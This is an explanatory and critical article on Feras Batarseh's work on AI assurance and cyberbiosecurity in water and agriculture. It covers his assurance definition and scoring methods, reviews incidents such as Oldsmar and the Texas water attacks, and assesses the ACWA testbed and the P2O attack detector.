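# Feras A. Batarseh on assuring AI in agriculture, water and critical infrastructure

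## What Batarseh means by AI assurance

Feras A. Batarseh is a computer engineer at Virginia Tech, a public university in the US. He studies how to check the AI systems used to run water plants, manage farms and make agricultural policy. He is an associate professor, according to Virginia Tech's *Feras Batarseh* page, and earned his doctorate in computer engineering at the University of Central Florida in 2011. He worked for the US Department of Agriculture for more than six years, and his first book, *Federal Data Science* (2017), dealt with AI in government and agricultural policy. He is now in the Department of Biological Systems Engineering and the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, Virginia's state-wide cybersecurity research network. He also directs the A3 (AI Assurance and Applications) Lab, according to his biography in *HydroVision* (2025), a paper on judging water quality from images.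 The lab's home page lists "show-stopper problems" that persist in the field, including explainability, security, causality, trust, and biased or incomplete data, and Batarseh uses the term "AI assurance" for his work on them.

### Pumps, sensors and bad data

A water treatment plant is a cyber-physical system, meaning machinery that networked computers monitor and control. Sensors measure flow, pressure or chlorine, and small industrial computers use the readings to open valves and start pumps. Operators monitor the process and intervene when needed through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), control software that long predates modern AI. An AI model is typically added last, and uses the same readings to forecast a quantity, raise an alarm or recommend a setting, so a false reading can lead to a bad decision.

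Outlier detection is the search for readings that do not fit the normal pattern. Sikder and Batarseh (2021), in *Outlier Detection using AI*, use a 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation that differs so much from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. That mechanism could be a broken sensor, an operator's mistake, a change in the plant or an attack. One common detector, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each set of readings and tries to rebuild the original. Engineers train it on readings from normal days, so it rebuilds normal readings well and strange ones badly. The difference between the original and rebuilt readings is called the reconstruction error, and an error above a chosen threshold triggers an alarm. Sikder and Batarseh call the choice of threshold subjective and want people who know the application to make it.

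Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from or acts on so that the model gives wrong outputs. Sikder's 2025 dissertation, *AI Methods for Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, whose committee Batarseh co-chaired, describes attacks that use "minimum perturbation", changing the data as little as possible to escape notice. *Trustworthy AI Solutions for Cyberbiosecurity Challenges in Water Supply Systems* (Mao, Yardimci and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoning as a persistent problem for AI in critical systems.

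Researchers rarely have access to real plant data because utilities keep it private for security reasons. Instead, Sikder and Batarseh recommend BATADAL, a synthetic dataset from a virtual SCADA system on top of a water distribution network.

### The definition, clause by clause

The definition comes from *A survey on artificial intelligence assurance* (2021), in which Batarseh, Freeman and Huang reviewed work from 1985 onwards and found "a tangled landscape of conflicting approaches". They define assurance as a process that runs through "all stages of the AI engineering lifecycle" and ensures that a system's outcomes meet several conditions. They kept the wording generic so that it would fit any kind of AI. Assurance has two pillars, the data and the algorithm, but they want to evaluate the system as a whole, at the level where someone takes the decision or action.

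The survey does not give a test for each condition. Tests for a model that sets a utility's pump speeds might look like this.

| Condition | What the utility would have to test |
|---|---|
| At all stages | Whether checks happen during data collection, training, installation and use, and again when sensors or demand change |
| Valid | Whether the model meets the plant's needs, for example by keeping tanks at the right level |
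| Verified | Whether each stage of development meets the conditions that the engineers set at its start, such as a hard limit on pump speed |
| Data-driven | Whether the outputs follow from recorded data, and whether those data are complete and correct |
| Trustworthy | Whether operators rely on the model about as much as its record deserves |
| Explainable to a layman | Whether an operator with no AI training can say why the model cut the flow |
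| Ethical in its context | Whether the people responsible accept the trade-offs, such as cheaper electricity against lower pressure |
| Unbiased in its learning | Whether the training data cover storms, droughts and holidays as well as ordinary days |
| Fair to its users | Whether some districts lose pressure more often than others |
| Resilient against adversaries | How far the outputs move when someone falsifies a reading |
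| Robust within its domain | Whether the model still works with a dead sensor or in extreme weather |

The A3 Lab's *Research* page quotes a definition that includes the resilience and robustness clauses in the last two rows, and credits all of it to the 2021 survey. The published survey has neither clause, and Sikder and Batarseh quoted the shorter version in December 2021, so the two clauses look like a later addition. The survey did identify deep learning's sensitivity to adversarial attacks as a known problem for assurance, but its definition didn't address it. Resilience and robustness are arguably the two conditions that matter most for a water plant.

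Batarseh and Freeman's book *AI Assurance* (2022) also has the older emphasis. Its subtitle, *Towards Valid, Explainable, Fair, and Ethical AI*, does not include security. The book has multiple authors and covers a wide range of topics, with chapters on precision farming and "dark data" in policymaking, according to the A3 Lab's publication list.

Batarseh's definition is usefully broad because it covers both the process of building an AI system and the outcomes the system produces. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) find that few resources for evaluating AI address both, and that few give guidance people can act on. Batarseh's definition doesn't provide that guidance either, since an engineer cannot test whether a system is "trustworthy" until someone has decided how to measure it.

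### Accuracy, software testing and cybersecurity

Accuracy is how often a model's predictions match what happened. High accuracy is evidence that a model is "valid" but little evidence that it meets the other conditions. A model can be right almost every day of an ordinary year and still be useless in a flood, or impossible for its operators to understand.

Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh (2021) argue in *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* that people will not adopt AI widely unless engineers can assure them that it will perform as intended "and without failure". Performance without failure is too much to promise for any system that learns from data. Freeman, Batarseh and three other co-authors propose a more modest promise in *The Path to Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (2022), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists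 among its publications. They ask for assurance that an algorithm will perform as intended, and they want engineers to quantify its capabilities and risks. This is closer to how safety engineers have long used the word "assurance". They use it to mean justifying a claim that a system will almost never do certain harmful things, with the rate stated as a number, such as once in a million demands.

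*Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* gives the usual shorthand for two checks in conventional software engineering: validation checks whether one is building the right system, and verification checks whether one is building the system right. Batarseh's assurance includes both but goes further because AI systems can learn, whereas ordinary software follows fixed instructions. A model that keeps learning can develop faults that no programmer put there. Even a model that stays the same can go wrong when the world around it changes, as Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh point out, so a test passed at installation does not stay valid forever.

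Cybersecurity overlaps with assurance only on resilience. Cybersecurity aims to keep intruders out of computers and networks, while resilience, in the longer definition, concerns what the model does once false data have got past those defences. Most of the other conditions would matter even without attackers. For example, a firewall will not detect a corroded sensor, which can distort a model's output as badly as a hacker can.

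### Ten points for published methods

The 2021 survey also has a scoring system, which is easy to misread as a safety rating for AI. It rates published papers about assurance methods. The authors scored more than 200 of them, giving each paper one point or none on ten metrics and adding up the points. A paper earns a point when:

1. its method deals with the inner workings of AI, and not with software in general;
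2. it sets out a formal method;
3. its authors report success rates from experiments;
4. a large dataset comes with the method;
5. the method suits big real-world systems;
6. the authors declare that they achieved an assured AI system;
7. the method has no obvious limitations;
8. it generalises to other AI systems;
9. the authors applied it to a real problem;
10. they compared it with other methods.

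Two papers got all ten points and fourteen got nine. Of those sixteen, all but two date from 2019 or later, and six are about explainability. The lowest-scoring documents include some that were never meant as test methods, such as the European Commission's 2020 policy paper on AI, which got one point. A 2020 paper by Raji and colleagues on Google's internal auditing of AI got three. Batarseh also graded his own work, and three papers he wrote as first author got eight, seven and four.

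The survey's scoring system is a useful guide to a messy literature, but it has a serious flaw as a measure of quality. Metrics 3 and 6 both give credit for claiming success, while metric 7, labeled "mentioned limitations", withholds a point from methods with visible weaknesses. A candid paper can therefore score lower than a boastful one. None of the ten metrics covers whether anyone else has repeated the result.

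Batarseh and colleagues concluded from the ranking that new methods should be specific to one branch of AI and one goal. The methods that scored eight or more were specific in this way and had extensive experiments behind them. That conclusion is in tension with a definition written to fit every kind of AI, and even more so with what Batarseh did next.

### Scoring the model itself

Sikder, Batarseh and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Scoring Methods for Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, moved from grading papers to grading models. "Model-agnostic" means the method does not depend on which algorithm the model uses. They also wanted it to work in any field, from banking to healthcare. They built two pipelines, each with three algorithms that lead to the final scores.

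The Adversarial Logging Scoring Pipeline mainly deals with attacks. Its parts run in parallel. It optimises the model with game theory, the mathematics of players who respond to each other's moves. It also scores a log of the model's actions to detect inputs that an adversary has doctored, and checks the training datasets, where poisoning can start.

The Requirements Feedback Scoring Pipeline runs in sequence and depends on its users. It uses a Bayesian search for the best hyper-parameters, the settings that an engineer fixes before training, such as the size of a network. In a Bayesian search, the results so far generally guide what to try next. For goals that cannot be measured directly, such as ethics, the pipeline combines what users say with statistical measures into a score.

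The researchers collected data, tried the pipelines on several cases, including a water distribution network and a telecommunications network, and compared the results. Such a trial can show that one procedure runs on two very different networks, but not that a high score predicts safe behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to score several systems, deploy them and see which ones failed.

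*Model-Agnostic Scoring Methods for Artificial Intelligence Assurance* also addresses an objection it describes as widely held, that nobody can reach several assurance goals at once without major trade-offs. How much a trade-off matters depends on how one adds up the scores.

### An illustration: nitrate in treated water

The plant, numbers and formula in this example are invented, not taken from Sikder and colleagues. A model predicts the nitrate in treated water from other sensors' readings. The US legal limit is 10 milligrams per litre, measured as nitrogen. On clean test data, the model is within half a milligram per litre 97% of the time, so it scores 0.97 for accuracy. It scores 0.90 for explainability, 0.95 for fairness and 0.88 for robustness to ordinary faults.

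A tester then simulates an attack. In 100 cases where the true level is above the limit, she shifts one input by 3%, too little for the plant's outlier detector to flag. The model now classifies the water as safe in 80 of those cases, so its resilience score is 0.20.

A simple way to combine the five results is a weighted average,

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅,

where each s is a score, each w is its weight and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.2 the model gets 0.78, which looks respectable. A second model that scored 0.78 on everything would get the same total, and no operator would think the two equally safe. If resilience carries a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the first model drops to 0.49. Nothing about the model has changed between those two totals. A stricter rule would take the lowest score as the overall result, here 0.20, or set a pass mark for each condition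 and reject any model that misses one.

Sikder and Batarseh suggest using an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a measure of safety and security. The error measures how unusual a reading looks, so a low error would not rule out an attack like the one in the example, which succeeded because the reading looked normal.

### Can a pump controller be fair?

"Unbiased" is the easiest of the three moral-sounding conditions to measure. Sikder and Batarseh list selection bias, omitted variables and system drift among the common kinds of bias, and all three can affect a pump's controller. If a controller was trained only on dry-weather data, an engineer can detect that bias by comparing the training data with the plant's records, and can check whether the errors are larger in wet months. Sikder and Batarseh also warn that outliers sometimes carry important information, so cleaning the data too aggressively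 may make things worse, for example by removing the one great storm in ten years of readings.

Assessing whether a system is "fair" takes one more step, because someone must first decide which groups to compare and how much difference between them is acceptable. Pump settings determine who gets low pressure on a hot afternoon, and a utility can compare how many hours each district spends below minimum pressure. But a district at the top of a hill will have lower pressure than one in the valley under any controller.

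In this setting, a score for "ethical" records the opinions of the people asked and is not a measurement. Batarseh and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that ethical considerations vary by context and that people, usually experts from other fields, must judge them. The 2022 pipeline asks users, so the score will change if the utility asks its accountants instead of its customers.

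Batarseh and his co-authors only partly answer whether a single total can hide a fatal weakness. Sikder and colleagues score goals such as explainability, safety and security separately, so a reader can at least see a low score. The survey adds that different fields need different trade-offs, and gives the example that safety matters more in defence than in education or energy. That is an odd choice, because Sikder and Batarseh warned in the same year that an attack on a small power grid could wreck expensive equipment. The survey's own ranking also hides weaknesses behind a total. Batarseh's 2013 paper and a 2018 paper by Mason both score seven, but the first earned points for its dataset, the size of the system and a real application, while the second earned none for any of these.

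*ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, a NIST presentation on the agency's AI evaluation programme, describes a planned instrument for measuring whether a system keeps working across real-world settings. The result is a tree of measures, "not a single real-valued score", with branches for the qualities that NIST associates with trustworthy AI, including security and resilience. The nitrate model's 0.20 would appear on its own branch, where an operator could see it before switching the model on.

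## Why he treats water and farms as a special security problem

Batarseh's definition of assurance would apply equally well to a bank, but he concentrates on water and farming because tampering with their computers can poison people, pollute rivers or ruin crops. This problem is called cyberbiosecurity, a term that Virginia Tech says originated there. The university's *'Curious Conversations' podcast* (2024) defines it as protecting biological systems from cyberattacks.

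### Between cybersecurity and biosecurity

Biosecurity protects living things from disease and pests, including those spread on purpose. At a water utility, the theft of customers' bank details is a cybersecurity problem, and a parasite in the reservoir is a biosecurity problem. If someone falsifies the chlorine readings so that the plant adds too little and microbes survive, the utility has a cyberbiosecurity problem.

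Cyberbiosecurity extends beyond water. *Cyberbiosecurity Workforce Preparation* (Adeoye, Lindberg and colleagues, 2024), which Batarseh co-wrote, places the field where the life sciences meet the digital world. In the podcast interview transcribed as *AI and Securing Water Systems with Feras Batarseh* (Virginia Tech), he gives the example of a biology lab whose sampling machines and microscopes now have internet addresses, so an intruder could use them to reach dangerous chemicals or pathogens.

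Batarseh thinks the field needs its own classification of attacks. Many security teams use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics from the non-profit MITRE. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Batarseh co-wrote, summarises ATT&CK's 14 tactics and describes the one called "impact" as disrupting availability or influencing business operations. A water utility would also want to know whether an attack had changed the water. That is a fair reason to classify attacks differently, but it doesn't mean the defences have to differ much.

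### The argument for AI

Batarseh's case for using AI to defend water and farms has six steps:

1. Biological systems such as water supplies and farms now depend on networked controls.
2. A small change in the data can quickly cause physical harm.
3. Attackers use AI, and they can keep their changes small enough to escape notice.
4. Ordinary monitoring misses such small changes.
5. Defenders therefore need AI to detect them.
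6. Someone must assure that AI too, because it can fail or come under attack.

He makes most of this case in the podcast, where he speaks of "minimal changes". Sikder's dissertation uses the more technical term, minimum perturbation. Batarseh told Virginia Tech that the most pressing reason to use AI is that "our adversaries are using AI", and he called AI "the only way today" to detect and counter them.

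### Old controls and few staff

Plenty of evidence shows that water systems rely on vulnerable computers. Rose (2024), in *Water system cybersecurity threats and vulnerabilities*, reported that US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspectors found that over 70% of water systems did not comply with the Safe Drinking Water Act and that some had critical vulnerabilities. Batarseh says staff at most of the treatment plants he has dealt with know there is a problem, but the plants cannot afford to do much about it.

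Small farms have even less help. Some "don't even have an IT staff", Jonathan Braley told Virginia Tech. Braley directs the Food and Agriculture Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a member-funded body that shares warnings and guidance about cyberattacks. One of Batarseh's projects aims to detect threats to the GPS systems in machinery on large farms. According to the university, Chinese companies usually make the firmware, the built-in software that runs these systems, and outsiders can often switch it on or off remotely. The university gives no example of an attacker doing this to a farm.

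The center grew out of an industry group formed in 2013 and took its present form in spring 2024. Virginia Tech is a founding member of its university partner programme, along with Iowa State, Nebraska and Purdue. Batarseh sits on the Virginia Tech committee that deals with the center, and says the university is helping the center build a repository of different kinds of attack. The repository would be useful because data on attacks are scarce. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that companies often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and that the FBI withholds some victims' names.

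### Thirty incidents in food and farming

Kulkarni and colleagues found 34 publicly documented incidents from July 2011 to April 2023. They grouped these by organisation, which left 30. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, accounts for 17 of them.

| Kind of incident | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 17 | The meat producer JBS closed nine US plants for several days and paid $11 million |
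| Data breach | 5 | Intruders reached about 40 million payment card accounts at the retailer Target, which spent $202 million on legal fees and other costs |
| Other malware | 3 | The snack maker Mondelez lost about $180 million after malware locked 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops |
| Denial of service (flooding a site with traffic) | 2 | Takeaway.com could not process food orders in Germany |
| Unspecified cyberattack | 2 | Irrigation controllers in Israel's Jordan Valley stopped working for a day |
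| Software bugs | 1 | A researcher found flaws in John Deere's apps and took control of its tractors' touchscreens |

Some of these incidents affected farmers. Crystal Valley, a farm cooperative in Minnesota and Iowa, could not mix fertiliser or complete orders for livestock feed. An unnamed US farm lost $9 million when attackers used an administrator's credentials to get in and its operations temporarily shut down. But seven of the 30 organisations are retailers, restaurant chains or delivery companies, and several of those lost card details, which has little to do with biology.

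Some of the review's figures for financial loss are ransoms that attackers demanded, which are not necessarily what the victims lost. For example, the review lists $40 million for an unnamed food company that refused to pay and restored its systems from backups. The John Deere entry also doesn't fit the review's own rule of including only malicious attacks.

None of the 30 entries mentions a subtle change to data, contaminated food or illness. This is only weak evidence against Batarseh's argument, because ransomware victims know they have been attacked, while a successful subtle attack might never be noticed and listed. One entry does support his doubts about ordinary monitoring. The attackers who demanded the $40 million went unnoticed in the company's network for up to a month before they locked its files. But hiding in a network is different from changing a sensor's readings without being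 noticed.

Kulkarni and colleagues rely on hypothetical cases to illustrate subtle attacks on farms. In one, an attacker corrupts the soil acidity readings used by an AI tool that recommends how much nitrogen fertiliser to apply. The tool recommends the wrong amount, and the farmer loses money and pollutes the land. They also cite US Department of Homeland Security scenarios, such as someone altering a competitor's livestock records so that the animals miss their breeding window. These attacks are plausible, but nobody has documented one happening.

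### How attackers use AI

Most of the evidence that attackers use AI involves deceiving people. Braley told Virginia Tech that phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious file or revealing a password, "just got significantly better" once OpenAI's tools came out, and no longer had the bad English that used to give them away. This matters to a farm or a small utility because one employee who falls for an email can let an attacker in. The attackers in the $40 million case got in with a phishing email in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

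Batarseh says that adversaries are using "intelligent methods" to change the values of variables in American water. Neither of his two examples in the podcast, Oldsmar in Florida and Muleshoe in Texas, supports this claim.

### Oldsmar

Virginia Tech (2023) opened its announcement of Batarseh's water lab with the story that in 2021 an unknown adversary had hacked the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people. In this account, the hacker tried to raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Lye controls the water's acidity, but at high concentrations it burns human tissue. Batarseh told much the same story in the 2024 podcast.

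According to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, an employee saw someone log in remotely at about 8 a.m. on 5 February 2021 and ignored it because colleagues often logged in that way. At 1:30 p.m. an employee watched someone raise the sodium hydroxide setting to 11,000 parts per million, then changed it back. Officials said at a press conference that several safety systems would have prevented any real harm.

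In 2023 the FBI told CyberScoop that it "was not able to confirm" that the incident "was initiated by a targeted cyber intrusion of Oldsmar". Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the employee who caught the change had probably caused it. ABC Action News attributed the claim about the employee to the FBI, but the spokesperson it cited had confirmed only that the investigation could not establish an intrusion. The sheriff's office said its case was still open.

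The number may also have been a typing mistake. The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the water industry's equivalent of the food and agriculture center, suggested that someone might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the last two zeros. That would produce 11,000 or 11,100, the two reported figures.

Virginia Tech published its account after the FBI's statement and should have said that the hack was in doubt. Kulkarni and colleagues also present the incident as an attack and attribute it to compromised credentials. The 2020 paper they cite for the attack cannot support the claim, because the incident happened in 2021.

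If an employee did make a mistake, Oldsmar is no longer evidence about attackers, but it is still evidence that one wrong entry on a networked control system can set the dose to a dangerous level. The plant's computers were also vulnerable because they still ran Windows 7 a year after Microsoft stopped supporting it. The safety systems make it less likely that harm would have followed quickly, at least at this plant.

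Whoever changed the setting at Oldsmar, the incident most undermines Batarseh's claim that ordinary monitoring misses such changes. He called it a "slight change in the data" that only tools like AI could detect, but the setting rose more than a hundredfold and a person looking at a screen caught it. Braithwaite said the employee fixed it in two minutes. A simple rule rejecting any setting above, say, 200 parts per million would also have blocked the change.

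### Two towns in Texas

In the podcast, Batarseh says that attackers tried more than 35,000 times in three days to breach a system in Muleshoe, Texas. He says the plant shut its systems down after the damage was done, and that water treatment stopped for "a good amount of time".

He seems to have combined two incidents from January 2024. Miller (2024), in *Small Texas town foiled Russian hacker group that attacked its water systems*, reported that the login attempts, 37,000 in four days, were at Hale Center, a town of about 2,000 people, and that they failed. In Muleshoe, a town of about 5,000 some 60 miles to the west, hackers made the water system overflow before officials shut it down and took over manually. The city said the attack did not affect disinfection and put nobody in danger. A third town, Lockney, stopped attackers before they reached its water system.

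Unlike the Oldsmar incident, these were attacks, and the one on Muleshoe had a physical effect. Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, linked at least one of them to a Russian hacktivist group. But the 37,000 login attempts on Hale Center's firewall were far from a minimum perturbation. Hale Center's city manager learned of the danger when the town's software vendor phoned to say "lock down", and he rushed to unplug the network cable from the computer that ran the water system, according to The Star's *Tiny Texas city repels Russia-tied hackers eyeing water system* (2024). An IT contractor found the login attempts when reviewing the town's security.

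Operators elsewhere have also caught attacks themselves. CIRI, a research institute at the University of Illinois, describes attacks on plants in Pennsylvania, Texas and Kansas in *DHS-funded project helps improve cybersecurity for water treatment facilities* (2024). In each case, the operators noticed the attack and switched to manual control. These cases show that people can detect some attacks without AI, but not how many go unnoticed.

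### The attacks of 2026

The threat has since become more serious. In August, Jones (2026) reported a spree of attacks on US water systems in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. Investigators suspected groups linked to Iran. In November, the FBI said attacks had spread to at least seven states and caused pressure loss and flooding in some cases, according to KFYI's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026), a radio station's summary of other outlets' coverage.

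The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Some locked operators out of their devices by changing passwords and network addresses. The FBI and the EPA advised utilities to disconnect these controllers from the public internet, use strong, unique passwords, install security updates promptly and watch their control systems closely. The FBI also stressed being able to run the plant by hand, and none of the advice that KFYI reports involves using AI.

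This is much better evidence than Oldsmar for the first half of Batarseh's argument, that attackers are reaching water systems through networked controls and doing physical damage. It barely supports the second half, because an operator locked out of a pump's controller knows something is wrong. For a utility with little money, taking that controller off the internet looks like a better first step than buying an AI detector.

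### Small enough to miss, large enough to harm

Batarseh is right to worry that a subtle attack could still get past an operator. But smaller changes usually do less harm, so his argument depends on cases where a harmful change is too small for a plant's existing checks to catch. Sodium hydroxide at Oldsmar doesn't look like such a case, because raising the setting from 100 to 103 parts per million might go unnoticed but would barely alter the water.

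The danger from a small rise in nitrogen depends on the starting level, although Batarseh says that even a minimal rise is dangerous to health. A nitrate rise of 0.2 milligrams per litre would take a plant's water over the US limit of 10 if it started at 9.9, but would leave it far below the limit if it started at 2.

False readings can also hide a large change. The employee at Oldsmar could see the new setting on the screen. If an attacker had changed the dose but kept the displayed number at 100, the screen would have looked normal. Delay makes this problem worse on farms, where a farmer who applies the wrong amount of nitrogen may not find out until harvest.

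In these cases a utility needs something to compare the false number with. A technician can test a sample by hand, or the plant can install a sensor that isn't on the network. An AI outlier detector can also continuously monitor far more sensors than a person could watch and flag readings that don't fit the others.

AI monitoring may be worth having even if nobody attacks. In July 2024 DC Water, which supplies Washington and some nearby areas, told customers to boil their water because it was unusually cloudy. Batarseh argues that models trained on data about seasons and outside events could help treatment plants predict such problems.

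### Why the detector needs checking too

The last step of the argument is the strongest. Mao and colleagues warn that adversaries can easily target AI models, and that models can also have unintentional quality problems. A detector that uses data from the plant's own network may receive the same false readings as the operator. If it was trained on data that an attacker had altered, it may treat the attack as normal.

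A utility that buys an AI detector also needs evidence that it works, including when someone is trying to fool it. That evidence is hard to get in farming. Kulkarni and colleagues list ten recent systems for detecting attacks in agriculture, most of them based on AI, but say that the available datasets don't come specifically from farms and that most security tools of this kind are not in use. Many small utilities and farms also have nobody to maintain a detector or respond to its alarms.

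## Testing AI and detecting attacks in water systems

Nobody can fully test an attack detector on a plant that is supplying a city, because that would mean attacking the plant. Researchers instead use testbeds, small working copies of real systems. Batarseh's group built one, AI and Cyber for Water and Agriculture (ACWA), on Virginia Tech's Blacksburg campus. According to Virginia Tech, the team of AI specialists cut the PVC pipe themselves.

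### Tanks, pipes and soil

Batarseh, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *ACWA*, describe three layouts for water, each on its own table, and one for soil. In the line layout, a pump moves water from a reservoir into three 10-gallon tanks and a second pump returns it. The bus layout has a central pipe with two 5.5-gallon tanks on each side, like a water main with dead-end branches. In the star layout, water flows into a central 14-gallon tank and then out to four 3-gallon tanks, much as a central reservoir supplies a town. The soil layout is a shelving unit with four pots, each with its own irrigation bag and drainage tank.

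The lab's sensors take readings every 1, 5 or 30 seconds. They measure water level, flow, pressure, temperature, acidity, dissolved oxygen, nitrate, electrical conductivity and soil moisture. The lab has only one flow sensor and one nitrate sensor, both in the line layout, and one pressure sensor, in the bus layout. Its turbidity sensor, which measures how cloudy water is, is in a tank that collects water draining from the soil.

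Virginia Tech's announcement calls the lab "fully automated", but the valves that Batarseh and colleagues describe are manual. An intruder on the network could not turn them, so the testbed as described cannot be used to study an attack that closes a valve.

The 2023 paper lists 13 possible uses for ACWA, including pump scheduling, fertiliser experiments, soft sensors and the detection of poisoned data, but reports no detection results. A Virginia Tech thesis, *H2OGAN* (2024), describes later experiments that used the lab, in which a neural network sorted data into normal operation, sensor anomalies and malicious attacks.

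### The simulator

ACWA also has a digital twin, a software model of water moving from a reservoir into two connected tanks. The user sets the size of the tanks, the pipe, the pump and the starting chemistry, and the model calculates levels, pressures and concentrations for every second.

It first works out whether the flow is smooth (laminar) or churning (turbulent), using the Reynolds number:

N = vD/ν,

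where v is the water's speed, D the pipe's diameter and ν the water's viscosity. Next comes Bernoulli's equation, which treats pressure, height and speed as forms of energy that can turn into one another:

p/γ + z + v²/2g = constant.

Here p is pressure, γ the weight of a cubic metre of water, z height and g gravity. Real pipes also lose energy to friction, which the simulator expresses as a loss of height:

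h = f × (L/D) × v²/2g.

L is the pipe's length. The friction factor f is 64/N for laminar flow and comes from a longer formula, which includes the pipe's roughness, for turbulent flow. Other equations cover losses at joints, overflowing tanks and heat from the surrounding air.

The simulator makes nine assumptions:

1. Water is incompressible and has a simple, Newtonian viscosity.
2. The type of flow does not change during a run.
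3. Flow is either laminar or turbulent, with nothing in between.
4. The reservoir and tanks are at atmospheric pressure.
5. Water loses energy only through friction and on entering and leaving pipes.
6. Acidity interacts only with sodium hydroxide, and dissolved oxygen only with biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution. Otherwise, concentrations change only through decay and reactions in the water or at the pipe wall.
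7. Water temperature changes only through contact with warmer or cooler air.
8. Conditions are steady over time, and properties such as density stay constant.
9. The pipe's surface has the same temperature along its whole length.

Batarseh and colleagues acknowledge that the eighth assumption may not hold if the temperature changes a lot. It also suits security research poorly, because attacks change conditions. A pump that stops suddenly sends a pressure wave down the pipe, and a model of steady, incompressible flow cannot reproduce that wave. The group presents the simulator as a way to compare theory with the physical testbed, but the 2023 paper doesn't report such a comparison.

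### An illustration: a false water level

The attack in this example is invented, but the tank comes from the simulator's sample settings. The tank is 0.5 metres long and 0.3 metres wide, and the water is 0.20 metres deep. Someone falsifies the level reading so the screen shows 0.15 metres.

The water's pressure on the bottom of the tank equals density × gravity × depth. At the true depth, that is 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.20, or 1,962 pascals, and a pressure sensor at the bottom would read about that. The reported depth implies a pressure of only about 1,472 pascals, which is about 490 less. If the sensors' ordinary errors never add up to more than 150 pascals, a rule that flags any gap above 200 would catch the false level without any AI.

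If someone falsifies the pressure as well, so that it reads 1,472, the two sensors agree and the check passes. A flow meter could still reveal the falsification, because the tank holds 7.5 litres more than the false level implies. But if all the networked readings are falsified consistently, no software that relies on them can detect it. Someone would have to measure the tank with a ruler or read a gauge that isn't on the network.

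The sample output that Batarseh and colleagues print would fail this check. It shows a tank with 3.07 metres of water and a pressure of 14.68 pounds per square inch at the bottom, which is roughly atmospheric pressure. Water that deep should add more than 4 pounds per square inch. The two numbers may come from different runs, but anyone training a detector on the simulator's data should first find out whether they do.

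### The "only lab" claim

In the 2024 Virginia Tech podcast, Batarseh called ACWA "the only lab that can simulate cyber incidents on water systems". He said a similar system in Singapore "does not have the cyber component". His 2023 paper contradicts the first claim. It compares ACWA with seven older testbeds and describes three of them, SWaT, WADI and FACIES, as "explicitly developed for studying the effects of attacks".

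| Testbed | What it consists of | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| WaterBox | A reservoir, district tanks and valves that imitate demand | Monitoring and control |
| EARNPIPE | A loop of plastic pipe with taps that act as leaks | Finding leaks |
| SWaT | A six-stage treatment plant producing 5 gallons a minute | Studying attacks |
| FACIES | Five tanks that fit together in 14 ways, imitating a small city | Studying attacks |
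| Laso and colleagues' testbed | Two tanks holding 7 and 9 litres | Detecting faults and malicious acts |
| WADI, with its add-on SWaP | A distribution network with six consumer tanks | Studying attacks |
| Smart water campus | Water supply and drainage across eight hectares | Finding faults and using rainwater |
| ACWA | Three water layouts and one for soil | AI, security and farming experiments |

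He didn't name the Singapore system, but it was probably SWaT, which belongs to the Singapore University of Technology and Design and whose attack data his team had already used. *Realtime Management of Wastewater Treatment Plants Using AI* (Batarseh, Yardimci and colleagues, 2022) describes eleven days of SWaT data, four of them under attack. Another group's *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (2018) mentions several earlier attack experiments at SWaT, including one that used physical rules to find contradictory readings, as the pressure check above does.

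Two smaller claims in the ACWA paper are also wrong. Batarseh and colleagues say that nobody else collects data as often as they do, but Laso and colleagues recorded readings every tenth of a second. They also say the testbeds built to study attacks don't capture water chemistry, but their own paper describes WADI's chemical dosing system and water quality sensors. Whether or not ACWA was first, it is useful for studying irrigation and farm runoff because it combines soil, nutrients and several network layouts in one place, which the other testbeds don't.

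### P2O and the missing attacks

The group's best-documented detector came from its work with DC Water. The 2022 system had three parts, for protection, prediction and optimisation, a structure the group later reused in P2O. The protection part is meant to detect attacks, but the plant had no records of past attacks, so Batarseh and colleagues trained it on Laso and colleagues' two-tank dataset.

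That dataset covers 15 situations. One is normal, and only two are labelled as cyberattacks. The other 12 include floating objects, humidity, failed sensors and leaking pipes. The model is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a series of recent measurements and retains information from earlier ones, so it can detect trends as well as unusual values. It performed better than the other methods the team tried.

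| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detecting an attack or other anomaly | 90.2% |
| Judging whether it was intentional | 74% |
| Identifying which situation it was | 70% |

In their summary, Batarseh and colleagues describe the first figure as "90% protection against cyberattacks". That is misleading, because most of the anomalies were not cyberattacks and detecting an attack doesn't stop it. The 74% matters more to an operator, who needs to know whether to call a plumber or disconnect the network. Laso and colleagues also recorded each situation separately, a limitation the team acknowledges. A model can do well on such data partly by learning to tell the recordings apart.

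Kulkarni, Yardimci and colleagues (2023) report in *P2O* that their protection module detected about 97% of intentional attacks on wastewater plants, though the journal's plain-language summary gives about 95%. They used data from SWaT, the two-tank testbed and a treatment plant whose data they could not share because of a nondisclosure agreement. SWaT and the two-tank testbed supplied attack data, but neither is a wastewater plant. Unless the treatment plant's data also included attacks, the 97% measures how well P2O detects attacks on testbeds.

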